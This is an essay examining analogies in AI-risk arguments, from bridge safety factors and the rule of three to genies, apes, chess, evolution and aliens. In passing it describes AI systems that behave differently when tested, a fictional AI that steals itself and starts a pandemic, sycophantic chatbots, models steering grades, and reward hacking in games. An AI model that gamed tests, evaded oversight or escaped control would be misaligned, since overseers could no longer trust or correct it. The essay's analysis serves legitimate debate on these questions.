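Whether a margin of three was enough depends on how wrong the calculation might have been. Tallinn said that the scientists later miscalculated the energy of a thermonuclear bomb. He probably meant the 1954 Castle Bravo test, which released about 15 megatons when its designers expected about 6. That calculation concerned a different quantity, but an error by the same factor of 2.5 would have reduced the margin from three to 1.2.

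For advanced AI, nobody can give a value for either the load or the strength in the ratio, and neither has a unit. The load would be something like the most difficult situation the system will meet, and the strength would be how difficult a situation can get before the system stops doing what its makers intended.

A safety factor also covers only the loads that designers anticipate. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge allowed for the steady push of very strong winds. But four months after the bridge opened in 1940, a wind of about 40 miles an hour made the deck twist, and the twisting reinforced itself until the bridge collapsed. Engineers had been building lighter and more slender suspension bridges for years, and most of the earlier ones had stood. An AI developer extrapolates in a similar way when they take a weaker model's good behaviour as evidence about a much stronger one.

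In a 2017 talk at Google, Soares compared AI alignment with computer security. Unlike the traffic and wind that strain a bridge, an attacker searches for the weakest point. A program might have a dozen small flaws that never matter in ordinary use until an attacker finds all of them and combines them. Soares argued that any system that searches hard for ways to reach a goal will tend to find extreme cases that nobody tested. In such a system, the weakest point matters far more than the average strength. He wasn't suggesting that people build a hostile AI and then try to outwit it, which he called a losing game.

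### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a product passes *n* tests without a failure. If its true chance of failing each time is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*. After *n* independent trials with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, it probably affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

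The rule shows how little testing can prove about rare disasters. In Koch, *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell asks developers to show, before releasing a system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a strict threshold. The comparison is with nuclear power, where people accept a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year. Demonstrating that figure by experience alone would take 3 million reactor-years without a meltdown. The world's nuclear power stations have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and several reactors have melted down.

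Nuclear engineers get such low figures mainly by calculation. Suppose a reactor melts down only if three separate pumps fail, and each pump has a 1% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million. Engineers can test each pump thousands of times to measure how often it fails, so they can estimate the risk of a meltdown without having to observe any.

Engineers can multiply the failure rates of backup parts only if they understand the parts and the parts fail independently. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators. Soares described a similar safeguard in software, in which NASA has three teams write the same program separately and uses the answer that most of the programs give. If each version independently gave a wrong answer 1% of the time, at least two would be wrong together only about 0.03% of the time. But when John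 Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program in 1986, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI systems trained by similar methods on much the same text may share even more flaws, so using one AI to check another may protect people less than we would expect from multiplying their failure rates.

Russell complains that developers of modern AI can't do the pump calculation. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), a talk to other researchers, he imagined an aviation industry that gave up on the Wright brothers' machine and bred larger and larger birds until they could carry passengers. The breeders ask the US aviation regulator to certify the birds, but it refuses because the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean in every test. So the breeders lobby Congress to get rid of the rules.

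Unlike the bridge analogy, the joke reflects the fact that developers train an AI system much as breeders produce a bird, without designing each part. Russell also uses it to answer companies that say nobody could meet a demanding safety standard. In his view, their inability to meet it results from the technology they chose and is no reason to lower the standard.

He wants proof that a system will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. He compares this to the upfront proof that regulators require for medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations. But regulators accept different kinds of evidence for these. They approve some medicines based on trial results, without knowing how the medicines work, and an AI company could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

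A clean trial record may be weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for a pill, because a trial is informative only if the product behaves the same way afterwards. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test wouldn't have revealed this. University researchers found the problem by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but an AI system could learn similar behaviour in training, and researchers have found models that sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

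Suppose a regulator tests 100 AI systems. Eighty are safe, ten fail often enough to be caught, and ten misbehave only outside the laboratory. The regulator rejects the ten it catches and approves the rest, so 10 of the 90 approved systems, or 11%, are dangerous. More tests of the same kind would not change that share.

The rule of three also doesn't help when a failure can happen only once. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell compares living with AI more powerful than people to boarding a plane that takes off with the whole world on it and never lands. The plane has to work forever, without a trial flight, so *n* is zero and the rule can't be used to estimate the risk.

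Russell's plane makes the problem vivid but exaggerates it a little, because developers can test parts of a system and weaker versions of it. Soares's comparison with a space probe is more exact. A probe's software doesn't have to be perfect at launch, because engineers can repair it from Earth, but only if the antenna, the receiver and the code that installs updates all work. NASA did this in 1997, when it fixed a fault that kept restarting the computer on the Mars Pathfinder lander. The comparison can help an audience see why researchers worry so much about whether people could still correct an advanced AI or switch it off.

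Requiring strict proof of safety can also do harm, which the engineering comparison makes easy to discuss. Marc Warner, who runs the AI company Faculty, presented the critics' case in a public lecture, *Human Led Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Critics say that nuclear regulation kept safer reactors from spreading, so more people died from coal smoke than from nuclear accidents, and that patients died waiting for slow drug trials. Russell, whose view Tallinn repeats, says that the nuclear industry ruined itself by playing down its risks. Both may be right, since an industry that promises too much and then has an accident will probably face stricter rules than one that was frank from the start.

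### Would you board this plane?

In 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They said that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that people would go extinct because they couldn't control AI. They then asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance that everyone on board would die.

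The figure comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted about 4,270 people who had published at two major machine learning conferences, and 738 responded. In one question, the group asked how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so at least half of those who answered said 10% or more.

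The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that only 162 people answered that question, so "half of AI researchers" was about 81 people. But AI Impacts gave the question to a random subset of respondents, so the sampling error on a share of one half is only about 8 percentage points either way. The bigger problem is that 83% of the researchers contacted didn't respond to the survey, and nobody knows whether they were more or less worried than those who did.

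Harris and Raskin also left out "disempowerment", which made their claim more extreme than the survey question. The answers varied with the wording. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general, the median was only 5%. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The answers are better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how large the danger is.

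Another problem with the plane analogy is that a plane's engineers know the plane. During the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers' estimate was close because they had seen engine parts crack. Nobody has that kind of experience with a superintelligence, and most people in the survey hadn't built the most capable AI systems of their day.

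A speaker using the plane analogy could quote AI developers directly. Warner's lecture includes a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10% to 25%. His estimate covers misuse and war as well as loss of control, and he said he wasn't sure it was easy to put a number on the risk.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in late 2023, and 2,778 researchers took part. The medians were again 5% and 10%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so "half" is the top of the range. These answers are nearly three years old, and researchers may have changed their minds since.

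A 10% risk of crashing on each flight would be easy to detect in a real plane. Twenty-nine test flights without a crash would be enough to rule it out with 95% confidence, and only the test pilots would be in danger. Passengers can also refuse to fly, whereas nobody can opt out of living with superintelligence once somebody has built it. A closer analogy would be a plane whose builders are deciding whether to take off with everyone already on board.

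### Jet engines made safe by iteration

People who think AI is manageable use engineering comparisons too. In May 2024, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Meta, compared working urgently on control of superhuman AI to demanding a way to make long-distance passenger jets safe in 1925. Nobody could have done this before the jet engine existed. Jets are now extremely safe, which LeCun credits to decades of careful engineering and gradual improvement.

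This is a fair summary of how flying became safe. Warner, too, admires the aviation industry for investigating crashes honestly and learning from them. But learning from each failure was possible only because investigators were still alive afterward and the industry could still change its designs.

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner. Two of them broke up in the air in 1954, after about 1,290 and 900 flights, killing 56 people. The company had put a section of the cabin through many thousands of simulated flights before it cracked. However, it had earlier pumped the same section to a much higher pressure, which happened to strengthen the metal where cracks would start. Investigators found the weakness by putting a whole Comet in a water tank and varying the pressure until the cabin split. Other manufacturers learned from the result.

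LeCun's comparison therefore depends on AI systems failing in small ways before they fail in large ones, and on the small failures resembling the large ones closely enough for people to learn what to fix. That may well be true of many faults, but it would be less true of a system that behaved well until it was too capable to correct.

His point about timing also proves less than it seems. Engineers in 1925 couldn't have designed a safe jet, but they could do useful safety work. Britain, for example, had employed an air accident investigator since 1915. In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, the interviewer cited LeCun's view that safety research was premature while nobody knew what form superintelligence would take. Tegmark similarly replied that not knowing quite what will go wrong is no reason to avoid thinking about it.

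### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning project, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. This brief analogy implies that the problem is remote and that people who worry about it are neglecting something more urgent.

But overpopulation happens slowly, and people can see it coming. A Martian colony would grow from a hundred people to a thousand long before it ran out of room, so its residents would have years to respond. The comparison holds only if dangerous AI would give the same kind of warning. The word "evil" also implies malice, which the argument for AI risk doesn't depend on.

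Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there. In his version, the first settlers would face the problem on arrival, and people are already building the rocket. That fits AI better in one respect, since companies are openly trying to build very capable systems. But it assumes the danger, which Ng disputed. Everyone knows that Mars has no breathable air, while people still disagree about whether advanced AI would be deadly by default.

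### AI as normal technology

The most developed reassuring comparison is in "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that its effects will arrive over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

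In their main argument, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a technology from its spread. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially in places such as hospitals, where mistakes have serious consequences and regulators are strict. Slow adoption gives people time to find faults.

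They also reject the idea that safety depends on building a perfectly aligned system. Engineers already know how to limit the damage from parts they don't fully trust. They can restrict what a program can access, monitor it, and install the equivalent of a circuit breaker, which cuts the power regardless of why the current rose. The comparison is useful here because it shifts attention from an AI system's goals to its access.

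Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". They argued that AI is already spreading much faster than electricity did, partly because workers can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employers to reorganise. They also expect AI to speed up research, including AI research. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system might also help a factory owner work out how to rearrange the factory.

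The two sides are partly measuring different kinds of adoption. The Pew figures given earlier, with nearly half of American adults using chatbots by February 2026, show that people quickly adopt AI as a source of answers. The argument about control depends mostly on people putting AI in charge, as a hospital would if it let a chatbot manage patients instead of only advising doctors. Circuit breakers also protect people only while they stay installed, and a company that finds them slow or expensive may remove them.

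In a joint essay published in Asterisk in late 2025, members of both groups agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it reaches what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Most of their remaining disagreement is about whether that will happen soon, and the history of electric motors can't settle that question.

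## Comparisons with other minds: apes, evolution, aliens and genies

Many people who worry about AI think that comparing it with bridges or electric motors misses the main point, because those have no aims. They instead compare it with things that do, such as a cleverer species, a genie or a chess champion. Unlike the pollution and toxic-environment analogies, these comparisons treat AI as an agent. Each supports one step of the argument but relies on another without supporting it.

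| Comparison | Intended point | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Apes and people | Greater intelligence brings power | The cleverer side will use its power in ways that harm the other |
| A chess champion | You can predict a defeat without predicting the moves | There will be a contest |
| Genies and paperclips | Doing exactly what someone asked can be disastrous | The system takes its instructions literally |
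| Evolution and sweet food | Training a system to do something doesn't make the system want it | AI training works enough like natural selection |
| Alien visitors | A capable mind may be nothing like a human one | AI will be unfamiliar even though it learns from human writing |

### Apes and ants

Chimpanzees are stronger than people pound for pound, but their survival in the wild now depends mostly on what people do. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the worry that people could end up in the same position relative to machines.

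Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the point with a parable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Scott Alexander quotes in his review on Astral Codex Ten. Two million years ago, some gods are playing a game in which each sponsors a family of species. The god of the early humans expects to win because of their brains. The redwood-god objects that nobody can think their way into orbit, since a species would first have to evolve a body that makes rocket fuel.

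People make the redwood-god's mistake when they say that a program can't do physical harm because it has no body. Humans reached the Moon by thinking, which is enough to refute the general claim. But we can't tell from this example how quickly intelligence turns into power. Our species is about 300,000 years old and began farming about 12,000 years ago, so for roughly 96% of its history it had much the same brains as today and little power. People became powerful by building up knowledge over many generations and cooperating in large numbers. An AI system might gain power faster because it would start with most of what people have written down, but we can't infer from the history of apes whether it would.

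The book also tells a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that people could make each step harder, for example by guarding the AI's files better or tightening laboratory security. Apes had no such options, because they didn't design people, test them or decide when to release them.

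The comparison is also weak evidence that the more powerful side wipes out the weaker one. Transformer's *Book Review* says the book doesn't compellingly explain why people keep monkeys around. About 60% of primate species are at risk of extinction, mostly because people want their land for other uses, but some other species survive partly because people protect them.

Sam Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, instead uses ants, warning that machines may come to treat us as we treat ants. People don't hate ants, but they will destroy a nest to build a road. The analogy is good for explaining harm without malice but poor for explaining extinction, since roughly 20 quadrillion ants are still alive.

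### Chess and air conditioning in a TED talk

In his six-minute 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky argued that AI companies would eventually build something smarter than people without understanding it, that it wouldn't want what people want, and that nobody would get a second try. He said he couldn't predict how people would lose, just as he couldn't predict how someone in the audience would lose to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Anyone who could predict Stockfish's moves could play as well as it does, but he could still predict that Stockfish would win.

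In chess, we can calculate how reliable this prediction is. Under the rating system, a player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The best human players have ratings around 2,850 and the best programs around 3,600, though the two lists aren't strictly comparable. With D = 750, the expected score is about 0.013. In a hundred games, the best human player could expect two or three draws and no wins.

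We can be this confident because people and programs have played many games under fixed rules and from equal positions. Humanity has no such record against a superintelligence, and the two sides wouldn't start out equal, since people would begin with control of the factories, armies and power stations. A grandmaster who starts with an extra queen can beat the best programs. The outcome of a real conflict would depend on how large people's head start was and whether they had already given much of it away by putting AI in charge of things.

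The book makes a similar point with ice. As I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* explains, nobody can trace every molecule of an ice cube in hot water, but anyone can predict that it will melt. Here too, the prediction depends on established knowledge, in this case well-tested physics, and we have nothing comparable for superintelligence.

The chess comparison also assumes that the AI is an opponent. After the talk, the host asked why an AI would turn against people when it doesn't feel envy or anger. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that wants more and more of anything, even tiny molecular squiggles, will keep using more material. It might kill people as a side effect, or to stop them from building a rival AI. This is instrumental convergence, and the chess comparison depends on it or on some other reason for conflict.

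The host also asked how an AI might escape human control. Yudkowsky told the audience to imagine sending the design for an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. Even if people built it, the cold air would surprise them, because they wouldn't know how a gas's temperature changes with its pressure. Unlike losing chess players, the builders don't know all the rules, and people may be in the same position with a superintelligence that has discovered new laws of nature. However, no eleventh-century smith could have made a sealed compressor or supplied it with electricity, and an AI would likewise need the industry to use its discoveries.

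Both comparisons can make a claim impossible to question, because anyone who asks how AI could defeat humanity can be told that no human could foresee it. When the host pressed for details, Yudkowsky mentioned a synthetic virus that makes people easier to persuade, and warned that such ideas get harder to follow as they go deeper. Most listeners would find it easier to judge a scenario in which an AI moves money and pays people to do things.

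The audience laughed in several places, and many people stood to applaud at the end. Yudkowsky's admirers on AI safety forums disagreed about how well the talk went. One thought it was much better than his other appearances but still terrible, and feared he was polarising people. Another thought his raw emotion and lack of polish made him convincing as a scientist warning of disaster. A third blamed gaps in the explanation, such as why an AI would want resources, and the host's questions suggest that this was at least partly right. Yudkowsky also called for an international ban on large AI training runs that governments would enforce even at the risk of war, but a chess comparison gives that proposal very little support.

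### Genies and paperclips

Stories about wishes are a common way to explain what a dangerous AI would want. King Midas asks for everything he touches to turn to gold, and then he can't eat. The mathematician Norbert Wiener compared fast machines to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. In the best-known modern version, which Nick Bostrom published in 2003, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips turns the Earth into them.

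In these stories, the wish stands for the objective that developers give a system, and the harm comes from carrying it out literally. The harm requires no malice, as with the apprentice's broom. Some real systems behave this way. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), the host, Spencer Greenberg, describes AI players that were supposed to finish a race but learned to score more by going in circles.

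The genie analogy can wrongly suggest that a dangerous AI would be too stupid to understand what people mean. People who use chatbots know that they usually understand vague requests quite well, so they may find the analogy unconvincing. Soares, who was Greenberg's guest, separates two problems. The first is Midas's mistake, in which people choose a goal that turns out badly when a system pursues it very hard. The second is that people might choose a good goal but training might produce a system that pursues something else. He thinks the second problem is more pressing today.

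The paperclip story can illustrate either problem. If a factory owner asked for the paperclips, it is a story about a badly chosen wish. In Yudkowsky's version, some accident in training leads the AI to pursue molecular squiggles that nobody asked for.

Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference with several versions of Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers try to maximise how much users chat with it. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and forces them to chat. With one minor complication, it prefers artificial partners, so it kills the real ones. With a somewhat bigger complication, it finds that nonsense such as "SoLiDgOldMaGiKaRp" sets off its engagement detector better than conversation does. In the strangest version, it prefers angry partners, for no reason anyone could have predicted. Only the simplest Mink is a genie, and the book uses evolution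 to explain how the others could come about.

### The evolution argument, premise by premise

The argument has seven premises.

1. Natural selection favours animals that pass on their genes.
2. It didn't make passing on genes their goal. It gave them drives that happened to help, such as a squirrel's urge to hide nuts or a human taste for sugar.
3. In ancestral conditions, following these drives usually did help. People who liked sweet food ate healthily.
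4. When people became clever enough to create new options, the drives stopped matching what selection had favoured. People invented junk food and birth control.
5. AI training also selects for outward behaviour, so it will also produce drives that only happen to match what the trainers intended.
6. A superintelligence would have many new options, so its drives would stop matching those intentions.
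7. People wouldn't survive in a world arranged to satisfy those drives.

The first four premises are about biology and are mostly sound. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains why selection produces instincts. A squirrel that understood winter could plan for it, but that would take a sophisticated brain, and its ancestors had to survive winter before such a brain could evolve. An urge to hide nuts could evolve much more easily, even though squirrels appear to lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide.

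Birth rates have fallen, though a critic might reply that people have still done very well by evolution's standard, since there are more than eight billion of them. The average woman had about five children in the 1960s and has little more than two today, as one would expect if people wanted sex and companionship more than descendants.

Evolution gives almost no support to the seventh premise, which needs a separate argument, such as the one that machines could make the Earth unlivable as a side effect. The comparison is therefore mainly relevant to the fifth and sixth premises. It refutes the claim that a system that performs well in training must want what its trainers want. Whether AI will *probably* want something different depends on how similar AI training is to evolution.

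### Genes and trained weights

Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent. A system contains billions of numbers, called weights. For each weight, a computer works out the slope, which is how fast the system's error would grow if the weight got slightly larger. It then applies a simple rule:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If the slope is 0.5 and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.005. The computer does this for every weight, then repeats the process with new examples. In natural selection, some animals have more offspring than others and their genes become more common, without any slopes to follow.

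The human genome is also much smaller than a large AI model. It has about 3 billion letters, each of which takes 2 bits to store, for a total of 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At 2 bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference makes AI more dangerous. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and that the simplest way for a few genes to achieve this was to make people who really cared about their friends. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce a system that sounds friendly without being friendly.

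Critics think the same difference makes AI safer. People had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so selection could hardly have made them want it. But a language model can learn a detailed concept of human welfare from what people write, and training might connect that concept to what the model pursues. The supplement replies that a system can understand something without caring about it, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

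Both arguments are plausible, and the size of the genome can't settle which is right. But if AI training is too different from evolution to produce friendship again, as the book claims, people also need an independent reason to think it will produce badly aimed drives again. The book gives one. When users reward answers with a thumbs up, the ratings fit "help the user" and "please the user" equally well, so training may produce either. This argument is about AI itself and doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution.

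People also disagree about which part of biology corresponds to training. *natural selection vs gradient descent* observes that selection shaped the brain's structure and its rules for learning, whereas gradient descent is itself a rule for learning. That makes training look more like childhood than evolution, and most children turn out fairly well. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman defends the usual comparison of training to evolution, and compares human learning to what a trained model learns from the text in its context window.

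Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes a related argument, that evolution is evidence AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead. Animals learn all their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die, leaving only a slight change in the balance of genes. Human abilities could leap ahead once people started passing on knowledge through culture. AI training already keeps what it learns, so it has no similar loss to eliminate.

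Pope has also argued that modern people aren't ancient people in new surroundings, because each generation learns anew from its own environment. This is a good objection to using evolution to explain ambitions or beliefs, but it is weaker against the sugar example, since newborns like sweet tastes before they could have learned to.

### Blind selection and repeated correction

Kraus points out that no engineer could pause human evolution, check its progress, introduce clever tests and make changes. AI companies can do all of this, and they also have to build useful products and obey the law.

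Dog breeding may therefore be a closer comparison. People chose which wolves, and later which dogs, had puppies, and most breeds now rarely attack anyone without provocation. The comparison is also relevant to a different evolutionary argument, made by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, which *The Selfish Machine?* by Boudry and Friederich examines. Hendrycks expects AI systems themselves to evolve by natural selection and acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. Dogs evolved too, but their breeders did much of the selecting. Hendrycks's conclusion is more likely if competition decides which AI systems spread than if careful developers do.

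Like breeders, though, AI developers can select only for what they can see. In 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users too much. OpenAI told the model to stop, which Soares says largely failed, and within days the company restored the previous version. Evolution can't go back to an earlier version, but a developer can do so without understanding what went wrong, and only while it is still in control.

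Greenberg raised with Soares the optimistic argument that developers may be on course to solve the problem, because each generation of chatbots seems better behaved than the last. Soares replied that ancient humans would have looked well aligned too. They might have cared about reproduction itself, or only had drives that led to it. In either case, cleverer humans would be expected to have more children, so observing that they did wouldn't show which explanation was right.

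Soares is right if the two theories make the same predictions. But suppose a well-aimed AI would pass an unfamiliar test 95% of the time, and a badly aimed one 80% of the time. Each pass would then multiply the odds that the AI is well aimed by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Ten independent passes would multiply them by about 5.6, which turns even odds into an 85% chance. But if a badly aimed AI could recognise the tests, as Volkswagen's cars did, its passes would not be evidence either way. The argument therefore depends on how well the tests can distinguish the two kinds of AI.

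### What current models do

Soares's main evidence from existing systems concerns chatbots that have encouraged users' delusions. If someone asks a chatbot whether to tell a person with symptoms of psychosis to get some sleep or to call them the chosen one, it will recommend sleep. But in long conversations with such people, chatbots have sometimes told them how special they are. The developers didn't want this and had trouble stopping it.

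This fits the fifth premise well, because a drive to please users is close to, but not the same as, what the developers wanted. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk, replies that the motive is hardly alien, since flattery keeps people using a product and so makes money. She also notes that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by September 2025 and that open hostility towards them was extremely rare. But a drive can be easy to understand and still cause harm when new options appear, as a taste for sugar can.

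Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argues that the book it reviews never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. The book uses "want" so broadly that even the chess engine Stockfish wants to win. This is still anthropomorphic language, which credits machines with human traits, and researchers have measured how such language affects audiences.

When Changing Lanes republished the review in 2026, it added evidence against its own position. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. When Anthropic told them that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, the models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When a positive grade would lead to the punishment, they gave positive grades 3% of the time. The models seemed to be steering towards an outcome nobody had asked for, which supports the book's claim that AIs can want things, although wanting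 to spare someone a punishment is very human.

### Alien visitors

Russell once said that building superintelligent AI was a bit like inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves forever. The comparison is meant to stop people from assuming that a capable mind must share human feelings. People don't need technical knowledge to follow it, and most can see at once why they would want to know more about the aliens before the aliens arrived.

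Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, finds the comparison with aliens misleading. Aliens would have no shared history with us, while AI systems learn from human writing and people shape them to do human jobs, so he expects them to share many of our concepts. The book's supplement accepts that AI learns from people but reverses the comparison, describing people as the strange creatures whose words a language model has been trained to predict from trillions of examples. It argues that a model can learn to predict people this way without becoming like them.

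One reader defended the alien comparison because it admits that nobody knows what is coming. The reader thought friendly aliens were as easy to imagine as hostile ones, so the comparison was unlikely to make anyone overconfident. Barnett replied that the word makes him think of a Hollywood species bent on extermination. It probably has the same effect on many listeners, since people readily think of films. A speaker who wants to say only that an AI's motives may be unfamiliar can say so without mentioning aliens.

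### What reviewers made of the book

The Argument maintains that the only question that matters about a book like this is whether it is correct. By that standard, the book's explanations have to do more than make the danger easy to imagine.

Collier notes that in 2006 Yudkowsky already expected AI to have strange values, although he then thought people would write AI programs by hand. The book now draws the same conclusion from the fact that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Both arguments could be good, but this history suggests that refuting the evolution comparison wouldn't change Yudkowsky's mind, and that a reader who hears only the comparison may not have heard his main reason. Collier thinks that reason depends on a sudden takeoff, which the book barely defends, but Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs one.

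Alexander, who is much more sympathetic, praises the book's explanation of how AI could become misaligned but wonders whether this is the step most people doubt. He suspects that they generally ignore speculative disasters, a habit that has often served them well. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) gives some reason for this habit, noting that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. But it adds that someone with such a record could still be right this time.

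Kraus considers the book's case unproven but thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory. He says the authors tend to answer one analogy with another. When critics use nuclear weapons to argue that people can manage a dangerous technology, the authors reply that a bomb can't copy or improve itself. Kraus responds that bombs developed from other explosives, whereas superintelligence would develop mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. This exchange could continue for a long time without anyone learning anything about AI.

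### Barnett's case against analogies

Barnett wants people to rely much less on comparisons and to argue directly about AI. He accepts that comparisons can explain a concept, but he complains that people mistake them for arguments and come away with a detailed picture of AI that has almost no evidence behind it.

Barnett also thinks people choose comparisons for the feeling they create. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but tear your face off when it grows up. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a careful upbringing *can* fail. To conclude that it probably will, people need a reason to think AI is more like a chimpanzee than a retriever, and the comparison doesn't provide one.

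The post *analogy bank for ai safety* notes that the two things an analogy compares have to be similar in the relevant ways. Retrievers are safer than chimpanzees largely because people bred them for company, so the relevant question for AI is how much control developers have over what it learns to want.

Many readers disagreed with Barnett. One suggested replacing "must" with "may", so that a comparison only raises a possibility or refutes a claim that something is impossible. Barnett's essay already accepts this use of the chimpanzee and evolution comparisons, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how often people use comparisons to claim more than that.

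Other readers pointed out that sceptics use analogies too. People have compared AI to a toaster, Google Maps and, in Yann LeCun's case, ballpoint pens. Barnett agrees that Google Maps is a bad comparison, because programmers decided how it would behave, and he wants people to be equally strict with alarming comparisons. He says that in AI safety circles he gets far more objections for comparing AI to domesticated animals than he would for comparing it to aliens. One reply was that people have limited time and mostly criticise bad arguments for conclusions they reject. This probably explains the pattern, but it also means that approval from people who already believe AI is dangerous is weak evidence that an alarming comparison is sound.

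Barnett's own essay shows how hard comparisons are to avoid. He describes a future in which AIs are "born directly into our society" and become friends with hundreds of millions of people. A reader objected that this makes AIs sound like children, and so unlikely to kill everyone. Barnett answered that he had presented the passage as an evocative picture, not an argument. That is fair, but listeners tend to remember a picture and forget the caveat, which is much the same problem he sees in other people's comparisons.

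Another reader doubted that there is any alternative to comparisons, because the systems being discussed don't exist yet. Barnett calls his picture a straightforward extension of current trends, but that also compares the future to the recent past. It may be a better comparison, but people would still have to argue about whether the future will resemble the past in the relevant ways.

A more practical suggestion was to offer comparisons in pairs and explain where AI lies between them. A speaker could pair natural selection, which gave people a sweet tooth, with dog breeding, which produced golden retrievers. The audience could then ask how well developers can see what a system is learning and how long they will be able to correct it.

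## Real examples in place of analogies

Barnett wanted people to argue about AI directly instead of talking about chimpanzees and aliens. That was hard when there were few AI failures to point to. By the autumn of 2026 there were plenty, including break-ins at real companies.

Unlike an analogy, a real example is itself a case of AI behavior. A listener can dismiss a comparison to a genie by replying that AI isn't a genie, but that objection doesn't work when the speaker describes an AI system that cheated on a test. The listener will probably ask instead whether the case is typical, and whether more capable systems would do the same thing on a larger scale.

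Real examples have some of the same limits as analogies when the question is about scale. An existing AI system is a real example of AI but only a comparison for superintelligence. Similarly, a house cat is a real example of the cat family, but someone who has only met house cats doesn't know much about how dangerous a tiger is.

### Game players and news feeds

For years, the standard examples came from games and simulations. The boat-racing program that went in circles to collect points dates from 2016. A few years earlier, a program that played Nintendo games paused Tetris indefinitely just before it would have lost. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand by having people judge videos of its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. When a system scores well in a way its makers didn't intend,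 researchers call it *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*.

These stories are short and funny, and they show misalignment without malice. They are also an answer for people who ask why developers can't just tell a system what they want. But nothing was at stake, and the programs couldn't act outside their games. The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna has collected dozens of such cases. Her list shows how many ways a system can go wrong, but not how often this happens, because nobody lists the times a program played as intended.

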